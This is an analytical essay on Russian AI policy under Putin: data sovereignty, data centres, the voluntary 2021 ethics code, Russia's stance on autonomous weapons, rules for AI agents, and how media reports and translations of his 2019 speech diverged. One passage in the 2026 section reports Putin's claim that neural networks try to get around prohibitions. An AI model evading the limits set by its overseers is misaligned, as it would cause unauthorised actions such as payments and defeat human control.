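Putin addressed his remarks on data to federal and regional authorities and to scientific and cultural institutions. He called it a matter of technological independence and of "the sovereignty of our thinking, our values", according to Kommersant's *Путин призвал расширить цифровизацию данных для обучения российских моделей ИИ* (2026). Profil reported that two months earlier he had ordered the central collection of scientific and technical information for training large Russian models.

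This data differs from the patient records and customer files of 2020. A language model learns mainly from text, and a library or scientific institute can supply much of it without revealing anyone's diagnosis. Privacy is therefore less of a problem, but authors' rights and the selection of texts matter more. Putin asked for reliable data, and if state institutions decide which books and archives are reliable, they also influence a Russian model's answers about history or politics.

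Putin's infrastructure plans were the most concrete. He proposed public-private partnerships that would connect new data centres directly to existing power stations, RIA Novosti reported. He also wanted a modernised electricity grid, better cooling and more efficient use of energy, according to Kommersant. Two days before the speech, he had ordered the government to approve a programme of data centres in the coal-mining regions by the end of the year, beginning with Kuzbass in Siberia and Yakutia in the far east, Kommersant reported. The choice was probably also meant to help the coal industry, since data centres buy a large and steady supply of electricity.

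Distance from the war may be another attraction. Drones attacked several Yandex data centres in October 2026, in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir, according to Vesti's *Путин поручил утвердить программу строительства ЦОДов в Сибири* (2026). Maksut Shadaev, the digital development minister, responded that Russia should spread out its computing capacity and put it underground. Some Russian experts suggested old mining sites in the Urals and the Murmansk region. Remote or buried data centres would be safer, but they would cost more to build and connect, and Russia would still have to obtain chips for them.

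## The call for moral rules, and how the media reported the speech

According to TASS, Putin suggested in his 2019 speech that "the professional community and companies" think about drawing up "a set of moral rules for interaction between humans and artificial intelligence". His reason was that "human beings are the highest value". He added that nobody should invent technology for its own sake, and that the goal was a better quality of life and new opportunities for citizens.

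Russians would have recognised Putin's reason from Article 2 of their constitution, which calls people and their rights and freedoms the highest value and makes the state responsible for protecting them. Putin invoked the same value but gave the job of protecting it to the profession and the companies. There is some sense in asking developers, since they know best what their systems can do, but it also meant that they would write the rules for their own conduct.

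In TASS's report, Putin does not mention who would enforce the rules, when they were due or what would happen to a company that ignored them. He does not mention weapons either. "Interaction" suggests a customer talking to a bank's automated assistant, or perhaps a patient whose scan a program has read. A drone that picks its own target also affects people, but few would call that interaction. The national strategy had already called for ethical rules a month before the speech.

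### The 2021 code of ethics

The government acted before the companies did. On 19 August 2020 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin approved a "concept" for regulating AI and robotics until 2024, which Defense One's *Putin Urges AI Limits* described as the first government order of its kind in Russia. It puts human well-being and safety first, calls for developers to make a "reasonable assessment" of risks to life and health, and prohibits AI systems from harming a person on their own initiative.

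The AI Alliance published the code in October 2021. ITMO University, a signatory, says the alliance worked on it with the Ministry of Economic Development and the government's Analytical Center. The alliance's six founding members all signed, as did Rosatom, the telecoms company Rostelecom, the Skolkovo innovation centre and several leading universities. ITMO traces the code to the requirements of the national strategy and does not mention Putin's speech. The speech may have sped up the work, but Russia would probably have had a code without it.

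Joining the AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021) is voluntary, and the code calls its provisions recommendations. A company that joins should appoint an ethics officer, if possible within two months. A commission considers applications and keeps a public register of members, and the AI Alliance provides its secretariat. The code contains no penalties, complaints procedure or way to remove a member from the register. It offers an incentive to join, because the state may consider membership when deciding whom to support.

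The document is voluntary, but some of its duties are fairly demanding. Signatories should not hand moral choices over to a machine, and a person or a company must always answer for what an AI system does. People should be able to cancel a system's decisions, but only "where reasonably applicable". When users' rights are at stake, companies are encouraged to tell them that they are dealing with AI and to let them end the conversation. The use of strong AI should be under state control, a requirement the document covers in one sentence.

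Under the code, companies should check that their algorithms and data do not "intentionally" discriminate. That word matters because a bank that trains a lending program on its past decisions may refuse one ethnic group more often without anyone intending it. The code encourages companies to look for unintended discrimination too, but does not oblige them to. It also exempts rules that openly treat groups of users differently.

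Putin had left open whether the rules would cover weapons. The code excludes them, since it covers only systems "used exclusively for civil (not military) purposes". The law firm Hogan Lovells likewise describes Russia's principles as non-binding and limited to civil development.

The voluntary code still has some value because it applies only to matters that Russian legislation does not yet regulate. Interest in it also continued after the signing. MGIMO's *Anna Abramova took part in the AI Journey conference* describes a member of the commission discussing the code at the 2022 conference, and in December 2024 the AI Alliance's ethics site published further principles for general-purpose robots. Neither shows that a company changed or withdrew a product because of the code, which would be a better test of its effect.

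*Russia China Alliance Would Build Artificial Intelligence for Dictators*, a 2024 opinion article in The Moscow Times, reports that Putin later called for an update and interprets his interest in ethics as a wish for models that conform to the Kremlin's will. By then he was complaining that Western models were hostile to Russian culture, whereas his moral argument in 2019 had been about human beings in general. The 2021 code already contained both ideas, since it lists the preservation of "traditions" and of spiritual and cultural values alongside individual rights. A chatbot that criticises a national tradition could satisfy one of these principles and break the other, and the code gives companies little help in choosing between them.

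### Limits on AI, but not on weapons

The main charge in a 2020 article by Defense One, an American news site on military affairs, was that Russia wanted AI rules for other countries but not for itself. The article's subtitle was "But for Thee, Not Me?" In a speech to the United Nations in September 2020, Putin had warned that digital technologies could fall into the hands of extremists, and he asked member states for AI rules that would support military and technological security, morality and tradition. Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, had called in April 2019 for a comprehensive international framework "as quickly as possible". Yet Russia opposed international regulation of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision.

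According to Defense One, Russia's main reason was that the discussion was premature, because AI could not yet run a truly autonomous weapon. Russia offered "meaningful human control" over future weapons as something countries could agree on. The Ministry of Defence gave similar assurances. Ruslan Tsalikov, the first deputy defence minister, said in August 2020 that AI would help soldiers process information and decide faster but would not replace them.

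The argument about timing has some merit, because a treaty has to define what it bans, and it is hard to define a weapon that nobody has built. But in 1995 states agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before armies had put them into general use, and Russia later joined that ban. Waiting also makes a ban harder to agree on, since a government is less willing to give up a weapon it has already bought.

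In UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russian diplomats have argued that existing humanitarian law is enough and that each state should decide for itself how to keep human control. This makes the offer of human control weaker than it sounds, because one army could require an officer to approve every strike while another could count switching the system on as control.

Whether this is hypocrisy depends on the Russian statement in question. Putin could consistently warn about extremists and oppose a weapons treaty, because a state can want to keep a technology from terrorists and still use it in its own army. Patrushev's appeal is much harder to defend. He wanted urgent rules to stop AI from undermining international security, and it is difficult to see how such rules could leave out weapons or be both urgent and premature. The Defense One article was more cautious than its subtitle, and allowed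 that it might be too soon to judge Russian AI ethics.

Later events mostly support the charge. In December 2023 Russia was one of only four countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, even though the resolution did not ban anything. Both armies in the war in Ukraine have used drones that can follow a target on their own after a pilot selects it, which makes the claim that the technology is too far off less convincing.

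Putin remained open to international rules. Speaking at AI Journey in December 2020, he compared AI with nuclear energy, including its military uses, and said that the danger depended on how carefully people handled it, according to a published extract from the transcript. TASS's *Control of AI can be similar to nuclear non-proliferation rules* reports that he went further in November 2023, saying that countries could agree on common principles for AI as they had for nuclear technology. Such an arrangement suits Russia better for nuclear weapons than it would for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, including Russia, and its other members promise not to acquire such weapons. A similar agreement on AI would favour whoever was ahead when countries signed it, and Putin said at the same conference that Russia still had some catching up to do. An AI agreement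 would also be harder to verify, because inspectors can measure stocks of uranium but anyone with a copy of an AI model can make another.

Putin did not want bans before countries reached an agreement. According to LBC's *Vladimir Putin to boost AI work in Russia*, he said that "if we ban something, it will develop elsewhere" and Russia would only fall behind. He expected countries to want an agreement as soon as they felt the threat of AI spreading out of control. He may well be right, but by then the systems they want to control will already be in use.

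### AI agents and Russian models in 2026

By 2026 Putin was asking for legal rules as well as moral ones. The legal rules were for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. Kommersant reported that at AI Journey on 26 November he said agents were already dealing with one another, signing contracts and making payments, and were becoming participants in business. He called this an "agentic economy". According to the state broadcaster Vesti, he wanted the law to define which steps agents cannot take "without human control and participation".

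Mishustin had made much the same request on 6 October. According to the state news agency RIA Novosti, he said that the authorities and business should set limits so that agents work predictably and do not cause failures. Neither man listed forbidden actions in his reported remarks. An obvious candidate would be a payment above a certain sum, or perhaps a contract that binds a company for years.

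Putin gave a reason for concern that he had not given in 2019. He said that neural networks were becoming smarter and more cunning and were even trying to get around prohibitions, Vesti reported. If so, a legal limit will not be enough. A law can punish a company after its AI agent has made a forbidden payment. To stop the payment, a bank must refuse to make it until a person confirms it through a channel the agent cannot use.

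He proposed that both the developer of a system and the service that uses it carry liability insurance for mistakes. This improves on the 2021 code, which holds that someone must always be responsible but doesn't say who pays. If a shop's AI purchasing agent ordered a thousand refrigerators instead of ten, the shop might blame the model, and the developer might reply that the shop gave the agent too much freedom. If both were insured, the supplier would have a better chance of being paid while they argued. But insurers will find such policies hard to price because they have few past losses to go by.

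The industry would again do most of the drafting. Putin asked digital platforms, banks, business associations and the AI Alliance to agree on the rules and propose them to the government. Sber could take part as a bank, an AI developer and a founding member of the alliance. Unlike in 2019, the government would receive the proposals and could turn them into binding law. But Vesti reported that on the same day Putin warned against excessive restrictions and attempts to block new technology.

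He also said that Russia itself must control the safety, quality and behaviour of its foundation models, the large general models that developers build other products on. The state outlets RIA Novosti and RT reported the statement. "Safety" and "quality" suggest technical testing, such as checking whether a model gives false information or helps people make weapons. "Behaviour" is broader and could include a model's answers about politics. Putin had been warning about foreign values in AI for three years, so he probably meant political content as well as technical testing.

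### One speech, several stories

Foreign readers in November 2019 could get very different ideas of the speech depending on which report they read. Much of the English coverage came from state media, especially TASS's separate reports.

| Report | What it led with | What it quoted from Putin | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASS (state), on leadership | Russia should become a leader because its growth and defence depend on AI | Education, defence, decline, bureaucracy | Moral rules |
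| TASS (state), on morality | People should draw up moral standards for dealing with AI | Moral rules, human beings as "the highest value" | Leadership and defence |
| TASS (state), on training | Russia needs more and better-trained AI specialists | Programmers, mathematicians, a "new generation of professionals" | Moral rules and defence |
| Sputnik (state) | AI research could bring breakthroughs for civilisation | The "step into the unknown", strong AI, young people | Moral rules, defence and the national strategy |
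| Invest in Regions (promotional) | The conference as a new platform for exchanging views | Thanks for the strategy, the duties of state companies | Moral rules and defence |

News agencies often split a long speech, because newspapers want short items on a single subject. They split this one too, and none of these five reports contains both Putin's call for moral rules and his remark that the country's defence depended on AI. As a result, people who read only the leadership story did not learn that he had proposed any rules, while the moral story gave readers no reason to ask whether the rules would apply to the army.

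The opening sentence of the story about moral standards was also firmer than the rest. In it, Putin says that people should draw up moral standards. In the headline he only "suggests" this, and in the quotation he suggests that professionals and companies "should contemplate" it. An outlet that copied only the opening sentence would have presented a tentative idea as a demand.

An English-language article of 11 November also led with "moral rules". It circulated through a news aggregator, and its original publisher is unclear. The article repeated TASS's English wording but referred to "robots", a word that does not appear in TASS's story. The word makes the proposal sound more vivid but also narrower, because most of the AI that Russians encountered in 2019 was software in banks, phones and cameras.

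The Kremlin's President of Russia website instead highlighted Putin's line about people's talent and energy, which fits the training story best. The Associated Press distributed a Kremlin pool photograph of the event, which the American publication Defense One later used to illustrate a critical article on AI limits.

Outside the state media, business reporters focused more on the companies. bne IntelliNews led on 9 November with the AI Alliance and Sberbank's supercomputer, citing reports that Vedomosti and TASS had published the day before, before Putin spoke. The Moscow Times also covered the alliance. The business news group RBC twice interviewed Marko Tkalčič, one of the conference's foreign speakers, according to *From Behavioural to Cognitive Modeling in Recommender Systems* (2019), a notice from his faculty, FAMNIT. The notice does not show how RBC covered Putin's speech. Concluding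 that Kommersant, Meduza, Reuters or Bloomberg ignored the moral rules would require checking their archives for that weekend.

### Solvency or viability

The English reports also translate Putin's test for state agencies and companies differently. TASS uses "technological solvency", and Invest in Regions uses "technological viability". Solvency is the ability to pay debts, so TASS's version makes the test sound partly financial, which is misleading in a speech to an audience invited by a bank.

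The Russian phrase was most likely *tekhnologicheskaya sostoyatelnost* (технологическая состоятельность). The noun can refer to a person's wealth or to the soundness of an argument, and with a negative prefix it is the legal term for insolvency, which would explain TASS's choice. The financial sense does not fit here. "Viability" is closer, although "technological strength" or "competence" might be clearer. The two versions also differ on whether the test measures "efficiency" or "effectiveness", because the Russian *effektivnost* covers both. A state company that produced a working Russian chip at very high cost would be effective but not efficient.

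TASS made a plainer mistake in the leadership story, where Putin praises Russian education in mathematics, physics and "the humanitarian field". The Russian adjective *gumanitarny* can describe humanitarian aid, but when applied to education it refers to the humanities.

Such slips also occur without translation. In November 2026 RIA Novosti reported in a headline that AI could become an even more powerful weapon (*oruzhie*) in human hands. The story's summary uses *orudie*, a tool, which differs by one letter in Russian, and describes it as being "for creation" as well as for causing harm, including in the military sphere. Few people would speak of a weapon for creation, so Putin almost certainly said "tool".
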